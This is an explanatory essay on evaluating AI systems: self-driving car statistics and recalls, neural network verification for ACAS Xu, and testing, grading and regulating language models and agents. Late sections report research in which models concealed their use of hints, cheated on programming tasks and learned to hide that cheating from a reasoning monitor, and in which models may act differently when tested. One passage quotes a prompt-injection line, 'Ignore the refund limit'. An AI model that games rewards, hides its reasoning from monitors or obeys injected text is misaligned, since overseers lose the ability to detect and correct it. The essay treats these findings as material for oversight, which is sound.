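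Testers can systematically vary a scenario such as a pedestrian crossing the road. Four walking speeds, five crossing angles, three light levels and four kinds of pedestrian (alone, with a bicycle, with a pushchair or in a wheelchair) give 240 versions. In each one, the system has to predict the crossing early enough to stop. A metamorphic test would also have worked here, because relabelling an object from "vehicle" to "bicycle" should not erase its speed.

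After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history and to consider that pedestrians might cross anywhere. In a simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the woman from 88 metres away and braked in time. The simulation is good evidence that Uber fixed the known fault, but weak evidence of how the software would handle untested situations.

### Why test miles are not enough

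Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. If deaths occur independently at the human rate, the chance of seeing none in n hundred million miles is e^(−1.09n). This falls to 5% when n = 3.00 / 1.09 = 2.75, or 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

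Other goals take longer. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, developers need about 96 deaths, because the margin of error on a count of k is roughly 1.96/√k. These are the distances for deaths and for reported injuries, which are about 70 times as common:

| Goal | Using deaths | Using injuries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Show that the rate is no higher than for human drivers, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
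| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| Show that the rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

Counting injuries gives an answer sooner, but a car that avoids minor collisions in town may still be dangerous at high speed. The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same, but developers update it constantly.

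*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, includes the objection that developers don't start from complete ignorance, because they take many precautions before a car reaches the road. A more realistic question is how much the miles add to their existing confidence. For example, suppose a car is either safe, causing 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, or dangerous, causing 10. The chance of driving 30 million miles without a death is 86% for the safe car and 5% for the dangerous one. If earlier evidence made the developers 90% confident that they had built the safe car, driving those miles without a death raises their confidence to 99.4%. If they started at 50%, they reach only about 95%. Much of the final confidence rests on evidence from before the drive.

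### Simulation, tracks and staged release

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers need other methods as well. According to the engineering news site GlobalSpec, they suggested simulators, scenario tests and pilot studies, among others.

Developers now collect scenarios in catalogues. They take some from crash records and test drives, and work out others by asking what could go wrong. A simulator can run thousands of versions of these scenarios overnight, including ones too dangerous to stage. But its results depend on how accurately it imitates the world. If simulated rain doesn't scatter laser light as real rain does, a car may pass in the simulator and fail on a wet road. Teams therefore repeat some of the scenarios on a closed track and check that the results agree.

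In a staged release, a company starts in a small area under easy conditions and expands as evidence accumulates. Waymo, a self-driving taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. It added freeways only in November 2025. Each stage reveals problems before more people are exposed to them, but passengers and other road users still bear some risk.

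### Safety cases and standards

On the crash trip, Uber's system reported no sensor or system failures. It worked as designed, but the design was inadequate. The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards of this kind, which engineers call failures of the "safety of the intended functionality". Developers following the standard identify conditions that could lead to harm, such as low sun or an unusual road user, and then improve the system or restrict its use. They also search for hazardous conditions they don't yet know about, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Patel and Jung's lidar tests in rain were meant to support this sort of analysis.

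A safety case brings the evidence together in a written argument. Its main claim might be that a self-driving taxi is acceptably safe on the streets of Phoenix by day. One supporting claim would be that the taxi yields to people crossing outside crosswalks, backed by results from the 240 scenario versions, track tests and road data. A reviewer can then check for missing evidence, such as how the taxi responds to children or people lying in the road.

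UL 4600, a standard first published in the United States in 2020, describes what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover. It lists many hazards and common mistakes for developers to consider, and it calls for independent assessment. It does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe particular tests, so developers can use new methods, but they can also select favorable evidence. The value of a safety case therefore depends heavily on whether the assessors are free to reject it.

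### What regulators require

Many countries in Europe and Asia apply United Nations vehicle rules, which require vehicles to be approved before sale. Regulation No. 157 has allowed approved cars to keep their lane by themselves on motorways since 2021. In January 2026, a UN working party backed a draft regulation for automated driving in general and sent it to a vote scheduled for June. The draft combines an audit of the company's safety management with a safety case, track and road tests, and monitoring after release.

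US manufacturers certify their own vehicles. In 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) noted that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, had not set a required safety standard for automated driving systems or proposed a test of their minimum performance. NHTSA relies largely on crash reports, investigations and recalls. States can add their own conditions, and California requires permits, which it can restrict.

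Some federal rules still require tasks that a driverless truck can't do. For example, the driver of a broken-down truck normally has to put warning devices on the road. An exemption described in Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) lets operators use cab-mounted beacons instead.

The EU's AI Act mostly leaves cars and aircraft to existing vehicle and aviation law. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed its first detailed guidance on making machine learning in aviation trustworthy.

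### Should companies release cars that are only slightly safer than people?

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, modelled US road deaths under different policies for releasing self-driving cars. One policy allowed the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the others waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. In the long run, waiting never reduced deaths under any of the conditions they tried, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* gives 30 years as the period for saving lives on that scale.

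The argument depends on how early release affects later progress. Suppose 35,200 people die on the roads each year, and self-driving cars do half the driving. Cars that are 10% safer would prevent 1,760 deaths a year, or 17,600 over ten years. Cars that are 75% safer would prevent 13,200 a year. If early release helps developers reach that level at least as soon as they would by waiting, it clearly saves lives. But if a notorious crash led the public to reject the cars and delayed the better version by two years, 26,400 people would die whom the better cars would have saved, more than early release had saved.

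A 10% rule is also hard to apply. Kalra and Paddock calculated that even a 20% reduction in deaths would take 11 billion miles to demonstrate, so a regulator could not confirm a 10% reduction before release. An average can hide a transfer of risk too, for example if passengers become safer but road workers do not.

Some critics consider human drivers too low a standard. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar*, points out that robotaxis add traffic and cites a finding that drivers are killed at ten times the rate of public-transport riders. This is a good argument for investing in buses and trains, but a weaker one for delaying a safer car, unless the car draws people away from public transport.

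### Waymo's record

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. These figures come or follow from Waymo's own analysis, which counts crashes regardless of who was at fault:

| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All with an injury | about 1,023 | about 182 |
| With a serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 |
| Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
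| Injury crashes from front to rear | 169 | 88 |
| Injury crashes with pedestrians | 93 | 7 |

That is 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious ones. The figures for human drivers are estimates. Waymo raised their injury-crash rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

The total distance is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it does not satisfy their test. Their calculation requires driving that distance without a death, and it uses a death rate for all US roads. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, and its cars used several versions of the software over those miles.

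An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), also found fewer crashes. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two analyses cover different periods and kinds of crash, and Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

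Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The human average also includes drunk and tired drivers, so the study doesn't show how Waymo compares with an alert driver.

Raw crash counts can mislead in the other direction. Land Line reports that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes recorded in California in 2026 by 19 November. But Waymo has by far the largest robotaxi fleet, and other companies don't have to disclose their mileage, so nobody can compare the companies' crash rates.

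### The freeway suspension

A self-driving car system can have a low average crash rate and still have a serious fault in one situation. When Waymo began its freeway service, one of its engineering directors warned that construction and police activity can be different on freeways (Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). In May 2026, Waymo paused the service after its cars entered construction zones. It recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

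The repair did not solve the problem. Eight more incidents occurred in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, a Waymo also tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). That day, Waymo tightened the limits on where its cars could drive, but three more entered a coned-off work zone on 9 November (Tiền Phong, *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*). California barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide.

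Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the resulting recall covers all 4,488 vehicles. As of 30 November, Waymo had no permanent fix and was keeping the cars off freeways. The company says none of the incidents caused a collision or injury. California will lift its ban when Waymo shows it has corrected the fault.

Waymo's second recall concerns a failure similar to Uber's. In May, a car stopped correctly when a police officer signalled. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the software did not retain the signal, and the car drove on and hit another vehicle. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November. Because the software in both crashes lost information it still needed, a scenario catalogue should include cases in which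 an object changes its apparent type or disappears for a few seconds.

NHTSA is also examining whether a late-2025 update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing lights. Most of the violations happened after the update. The freeway and school-bus problems both suggest that, after a repair, a team should test many new versions of the scenario, not only the incidents that led to the recall.

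Philip Koopman, a safety researcher who led the drafting of UL 4600, welcomed California's firmer approach, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). Restricting Waymo's cars to city streets keeps most of the benefit that supporters of early release want while the company works on a known fault.

### Proving a property of an aircraft system

Testing covers a finite number of cases, but a mathematical proof can cover every input in a defined range. A well-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers had calculated the best advice for many situations and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was too large for much aircraft hardware. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks, totaling less than three megabytes, to replace the table.

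Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the one with the lowest score.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University introduced Reluplex, a program that proves properties of such networks. One property is that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The researchers defined this situation exactly:

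- The distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet.
- The other aircraft is within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead.
- Its heading is within about 2.4 degrees of directly opposite.
- The drone flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the other aircraft at 960 or more.

Reluplex searches for an input that meets these conditions and breaks the rule. If it shows that no such input exists, it has proved that the rule holds under these conditions.

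The difficulty comes from the network's 300 hidden units, called ReLUs, which each output max(0, x). A unit is "off" when x is negative and "on" otherwise. This invented network has only two, with inputs a and b between 0 and 1:

output = max(0, a − b) + max(0, a + b − 1)

Suppose the task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Each unit can reach 1, so adding their separate maximums gives a limit of 2, which is not good enough. The solution is to consider every combination of on and off:

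| a − b unit | a + b − 1 unit | Output | Largest possible value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | a − b | 1 |
| Off | On | a + b − 1 | 1 |
| On | On | 2a − 1 | 1 |

In each row, the output is a weighted sum, so a standard method can find its maximum. None of these maximums exceeds 1, which proves the property for all of the infinitely many inputs.

With 300 units there are 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90, far too many to check one by one. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by starting without the on-off rules, correcting violations as they arise and splitting a unit into two cases only when necessary. It proved the head-on property for all 42 networks the researchers tested, in about eight hours of computing. It ran out of time on some other properties, and for a few it found inputs that violated the property.

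### What has become provable since then?

Newer tools calculate limits on the output of each layer, split only the units that matter most and use graphics processors to check many cases at once. The ACAS Xu networks are now a standard benchmark, and current tools solve most of its problems in seconds. An international competition has compared these tools every year since 2020. By 2025, its benchmarks had included transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, and image networks with millions of weights.

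Proofs about image networks usually cover much less than those about ACAS Xu. A typical proof shows that changing each pixel by up to 2 brightness levels out of 255 will not alter the network's answer for one particular photograph. It does not cover other photographs, such as one of the same road in the rain. Researchers can't easily prove that a car recognises every pedestrian, because nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show one. ACAS Xu is easier to check because its five inputs have exact physical meanings.

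### What a proof leaves open

A proof verifies only the property that someone wrote down, and that property may not be enough to keep an aircraft safe. In the head-on example, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. If they are at the same height, they are less than a second from colliding. The property requires the network not to give the all-clear at that point, but it does not require the network to give useful advice any earlier.

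In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran studied what happens when a drone follows the advice of the prototype ACAS Xu networks over a whole encounter with another aircraft. They made generous assumptions, including perfect sensors, immediate obedience to the advice and another aircraft that flies in a straight line, but still found encounters that ended in a collision. A network can therefore satisfy rules about single moments and still fail to prevent collisions.

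The calculations on board can also differ slightly from those in the proof because computers round numbers. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used rounding errors to construct slightly altered images that a network misclassified, even though a verification tool had certified the network against such changes. Sensors can be wrong too, and a proof about the correct distance does not help if the radar measures it incorrectly.

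### How far do explanations help?

Investigators could understand the Uber crash without a heatmap because the system recorded its classifications and predicted paths at each step, and the rule that discarded an object's history was ordinary software. A heatmap of one camera image could not have revealed that rule. This is one reason to divide a driving system into stages with readable outputs, even if the network inside each stage is opaque. When a car enters a closed lane, engineers can then check whether it failed to detect the cones or detected them and planned a path through them.

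Explanations are more useful for finding faults inside a perception network, such as when a detector relies on crosswalk stripes to find pedestrians. The team has to look for these faults before release, because the 1.2 seconds before an impact is too short for anyone to study a heatmap.

Verification tools can also produce explanations. When a property fails, the tool returns an input that violates it, which engineers can run through the network to confirm the fault. In 2023, Min Wu, Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett introduced VeriX, which uses a verification tool to find a set of pixels that is enough to determine a network's prediction. If those pixels stay the same, changing the others within a stated limit cannot alter the prediction. They tried it on traffic signs and on images for steering a taxiing aircraft. The guarantee makes these explanations more trustworthy than an ordinary heatmap,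 but the proofs take far more computing and become impractical for very large networks.

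## Do the same checks work for language models and AI agents?

Most of the checks described so far are meant for models that turn a fixed set of features into a number or a label. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, takes in text and writes text. Developers can still test it on varied cases and put a limit on its failure rate. But its answers vary from run to run, someone has to grade them, and the company that supplies the model may change it after the tests. Explaining a single answer is also harder, because there is no short list of features to attribute it to.

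A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word or part of a word. The software picks one of these, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Suppose a bank's assistant has written "The late fee is $", and the model gives a 98% probability to the correct figure, 25, and 2% to 35. About one customer in fifty will read the wrong fee. Developers can make answers more repeatable by having the software always pick the most probable word, but a customer who words the question differently may still get a different answer.

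An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that can, for example, look up an account or make a payment. The agent's software carries out each action the model requests, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again until the task is finished. Small error rates add up over many steps. If each of 20 steps goes right 99% of the time and no mistake can be undone, the agent completes about 82% of its tasks.

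### Repeating a single task

One correct answer from a language model is weak evidence, so testers ask the same question many times. If the bank's assistant gives the wrong fee 2% of the time, these are the chances that the test will miss the fault:

| Runs of the same question | Chance that every answer is correct |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 50 | 36% |
| 150 | 5% |
| 300 | 0.2% |

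After 300 correct answers, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate. That limit applies only to this question, in this wording, with this version of the model, so it doesn't cover a customer who types "how much if im late".

Repetition also cannot make up for a narrow choice of questions. Suppose the assistant always gets the same 5% of questions wrong and the rest right. A team that runs ten random questions 300 times each has a 60% chance of picking none that the assistant gets wrong, in which case it would see 3,000 correct answers. If the team asked 3,000 different random questions once each, it would almost certainly find the problem. It makes sense to spread most of the runs over many questions and repeat only the few where a wrong answer could do harm, such as questions about drug doses.

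Testers can also measure how often an agent succeeds on every one of several attempts at the same task. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) does this in simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. It compares the company's database at the end with the state that a correct agent would have left, so an agent that writes a polite message but doesn't issue a required refund fails. The best agents at the time completed fewer than half of the tasks, and their chance of completing the same shop task in all eight attempts was below 25%.

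Agents have improved a great deal since then, but agents with the same average success rate can still differ in reliability. Suppose two agents are tested on ten kinds of task, and each succeeds in 80% of trials. The first always completes eight kinds and never completes the other two. The second completes every kind 80% of the time, so its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is only 17%. A bank could safely use the first agent for the eight kinds of task it always completes, but it could not trust the second with any of them.

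A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it than it would with real customers.

### Grading open-ended answers

A correct explanation of a fee can be worded in hundreds of ways, so software can't check it just by comparing it with a stored answer. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare*, a 2025 paper, describes human evaluation, in which experts set the reference standard and grade the output. Experts can notice subtle clinical errors that automatic measures miss, but their reviews are slow and expensive.

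Many teams therefore use a second language model as a judge, whose errors they also have to measure. Suppose 1% of 10,000 answers are wrong, and the judge flags 95% of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones. It flags 95 wrong answers and 198 right ones, so the team would estimate an error rate of 2.9%, almost three times the true figure. To correct for this, people need to grade a random sample of both the flagged and the unflagged answers. A judge built on the same model as the assistant may also make the same mistakes.

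### When the vendor changes the model

Most banks and hospitals rent a language model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic instead of training their own. If the vendor updates the model in April, the results of a test in March may no longer apply. The customer can ask for a contract that guarantees a fixed version and advance notice of updates, but it still needs a way to detect unannounced changes.

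Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed test every night. (Innolitics sells engineering and regulatory services to device makers.) Suppose an update raises the error rate from 1% to 3%. A hospital that reruns 100 questions a night and investigates whenever at least four answers are wrong has an 89% chance of noticing within five nights, if the errors are independent. If the error rate is still 1%, it will have a false alarm about once every 54 nights.

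### What US bank examiners look at

SR 26-2, the April 2026 US guidance on bank models, excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI. The guidance's reason, quoted in American Banker, is that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". On 4 November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-54, gave examiners a framework for assessing how banks use these models. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) explains that federal agencies now use "super intelligence" for what they used to call artificial intelligence.

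The framework tells examiners to look at what a system can do and how much harm it could cause, not how sophisticated it is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), examiners can place each use in one of four risk tiers by considering seven factors:

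- the consequences of a decision
- whether the bank can reverse it
- its effect on customers or finances
- how independently the system acts
- how sensitive the data are
- whether the bank can explain the output
- where the model came from

Real-time credit decisions are in the highest tier, and AI-assisted underwriting is in the second.

An examiner might ask which accounts a refund agent can reach, how large a fee refund it can make and who can stop it. The framework distinguishes between having a person approve each action beforehand and having a person watch the system and step in when needed. Either kind of human control can become a formality. An employee who has to approve 600 refunds in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each, which may not be enough to check the account.

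The OCC also recognises that a single validation before release may not be enough when outputs vary or a vendor changes the model. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists several kinds of testing that examiners may look for, including red teaming, in which people deliberately attack the system. One such attack is prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that the model will read. For example, a customer's email might contain the sentence "Ignore the refund limit". The framework also covers systems that keep running normally while they do the wrong thing. A bank can limit the damage by capping transactions per hour and giving staff a tested way to switch the agent off.

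None of this creates new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. The framework doesn't set a maximum error rate or say how many tests to run, so two banks could test the same agent very differently and both defend their choice. Existing law is stricter in some areas. If an assistant gives a customer a made-up interest rate, the bank is still responsible for misleading the customer, and a refused applicant is still entitled to the specific reasons.

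### Examining a device as if it were a doctor

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper published on 18 August 2026, compares testing these devices to assessing a physician's competence. Medical schools cannot test students on every case they will meet, so they examine a range of skills and then supervise students in practice. The FDA is considering a similar approach because the range of possible inputs and outputs "may be too large" for the usual testing (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

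The assessment would have two parts, benchmarking and then clinical confirmation. Benchmarking would test the finished device, not just the underlying model, on prepared cases. Innolitics lists ten areas that these tests might cover, including recognising emergencies, calculating doses by weight and giving consistent answers when testers repeat or reword a question. A device could fail by sending too many people to hospital as well as too few. Clinical confirmation would check the device in more realistic conditions. Depending on the risk, a company might test it on past patients' data, run a silent trial, hire actors to play patients, have clinicians grade its answers to real cases, or carry out a full clinical study.

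Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. She adds that the pass marks should come from the device's written requirements, but that the paper does not discuss how to write requirements for a device whose outputs vary. Boehm's warning about vague requirements applies here. "Gives safe advice" cannot be tested, but "tells every adult with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance" can be tested with hundreds of wordings.

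The comparison with doctors has limits. Exam questions may have been in the model's training data, which would be a form of leakage. A model that passes a hard cardiology exam may also fail at easy tasks that a person who passed could almost certainly do, such as reading a chart or adding up two doses. It also matters whom the model is compared with. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the agency might compare a device with a panel of clinicians or with the median clinician. Even if a device makes no more errors than the median doctor, it may repeat the same error in every hospital that uses it, whereas one doctor's recurring error affects only that doctor's patients.

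The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics supports this, arguing that a study before release tests only one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. But patients are exposed to those failures until monitoring catches them. Suppose a device gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 1,000 and clinicians review a random 1% of conversations. On average, about 100 patients will receive dangerous advice before the reviewers see a case. Accepting more uncertainty is therefore reasonable for a device that suggests a cream for a rash, but not for one that adjusts insulin.

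These ideas are at an early stage, and the paper is not even draft guidance. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that the agency received hundreds of comments. The US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI. However, Innolitics describes a device cleared in December 2025 that used a language model for conversation and fixed rules for the medical decisions. The department may not count this device because the language model did not make the medical decisions. Hospitals have to check many other AI tools themselves. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that large academic hospitals examine such tools closely, but it is often unclear who must make sure they keep working.

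### Can a model explain its own answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. They generate this text word by word, like any other text, and it may leave out what determined the answer. A lender that uses it to explain a refusal could therefore miss the real reason, even though the text is in plain English and deals with the applicant's own case.

Researchers at Anthropic measured how often this happens in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When a model switched to the answer the hint suggested, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint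 was usually longer than reasoning that included it, so more detail did not mean a more accurate account of how the model reached its answer.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on tasks in which a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a high score. The model learned to exploit the hint in more than 99% of cases. In five of the six versions of the experiment, the hint appeared in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

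Suppose an applicant's postcode influences 20 of a model's 100 lending recommendations, and the written reasoning mentions it in 5 of those and in none of the others. Of the 95 recommendations that don't mention the postcode, 15 depended on it. So when a reviewer finds no mention of the postcode, the estimated chance that it mattered falls only from 20% to about 16%.

Later work suggests that a model's written reasoning reveals more on difficult tasks. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, but it may need to write out the steps of a long calculation to get the answer. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found that on such tasks, models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor that read their reasoning. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, repeated Anthropic's experiment in 2025 with more complicated hints, and the models' reasoning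 nearly always revealed that they had used them.

Written reasoning can help catch misbehaviour even though it is an unreliable account of any single decision. OpenAI researchers (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that a monitor caught 95% of cheating on programming tasks when it could read a model's reasoning, and 60% when it could see only the model's actions. When they penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. Developers who train a model to produce acceptable-looking reasoning may therefore lose evidence they need to detect misbehaviour.

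As with other lending models, a better test is to change the postcode and run the model again, but the lender has to allow for random variation between runs. If the model recommends refusal in 30 of 100 runs with the original postcode and 36 of 100 with another, the difference could easily be due to chance, because the margin of error on the difference is about 13 percentage points. With 1,000 runs for each postcode, the margin falls to about 4 points, and a 6-point difference would be good evidence that the postcode matters.

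### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers also try to explain a model using its activations, the numbers it calculates while producing each word. A common tool, the sparse autoencoder, describes the activations as a mixture of a few patterns from a large dictionary. People then label each pattern by looking at the texts in which it appears.

An invented model with only two activations might have a dictionary containing "fee" (1, 0), "date" (0, 1) and "complaint" (1, 1). Activations of (3, 2) could then be three parts "fee" and two parts "date", or one part "fee" and two parts "complaint". A typical sparse autoencoder is trained to keep the total small, so it would produce the second description, which has three parts instead of five. If its training data had contained no complaints, it might never have learned the "complaint" pattern, and it would have produced the first description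 instead.

Real dictionaries have the same weakness. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pattern for refusing requests that researchers found in conversations but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. Strengthening or weakening a pattern can also change a model's behaviour on some inputs but not on similar ones. The tools do sometimes work. In one project, adjusting the patterns for regular expressions, a notation for searching text, improved a model's performance on programming tasks that needed them.

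Other researchers are building tools that translate a model's internal activity directly into text. The text is easier to read than a list of patterns, but it can be wrong too, so a team should not use it as the main check on a model.

A bank or hospital that rents a model usually cannot see its activations, so it depends on the vendor to run tools that analyze them. It could inspect a model whose weights are public, but it would need specialists to interpret the results.

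### Should interpretation count as evaluation?

Lee and colleagues argue in their May 2026 paper that explaining how a model works should count as a way of evaluating it, if the explanation meets scientific standards. Looking inside a model might reveal a shortcut that the available tests miss, before it causes failures.

They set three conditions for an explanation. It must be falsifiable, meaning an experiment could prove it wrong. It must be reproducible, including on new kinds of data. It must also predict how the model will behave in cases nobody has tried.

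The paper's example is a model that translates "the doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. Suppose researchers find a part of the network that is active whenever this happens. If every doctor in their data is a man and every man is a doctor, that part might respond to the profession, which would suggest bias, or to men. Researchers can test which is right with a sentence about a female doctor, where the part should be active only if it responds to the profession.

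Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against their conditions:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which base their answers on concepts chosen by experts | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps, which show how strongly a model draws on each earlier word | No | No | No |
| Probes, small models trained to detect one property from the activations | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

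No method meets all three conditions, so the argument sets a goal for researchers more than it justifies accepting today's explanations as test results. Even with such a method, a bank would not know how often its assistant gets a fee wrong, because that depends on what customers ask. The bank would still need to run the assistant on representative questions and count the errors.

Prediction is the most useful of the three conditions for a team deciding whether to release a model. The team can ask the people using an interpretability tool to name 50 inputs on which they expect the model to fail, then test the model on these and on 50 random inputs of similar difficulty. If the model fails on 15 of the chosen inputs and 2 of the random ones, the tool has found a weakness that the team can confirm without trusting the explanation. If the model fails about equally often on both sets, the team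 has no reason to prefer the tool to ordinary testing.
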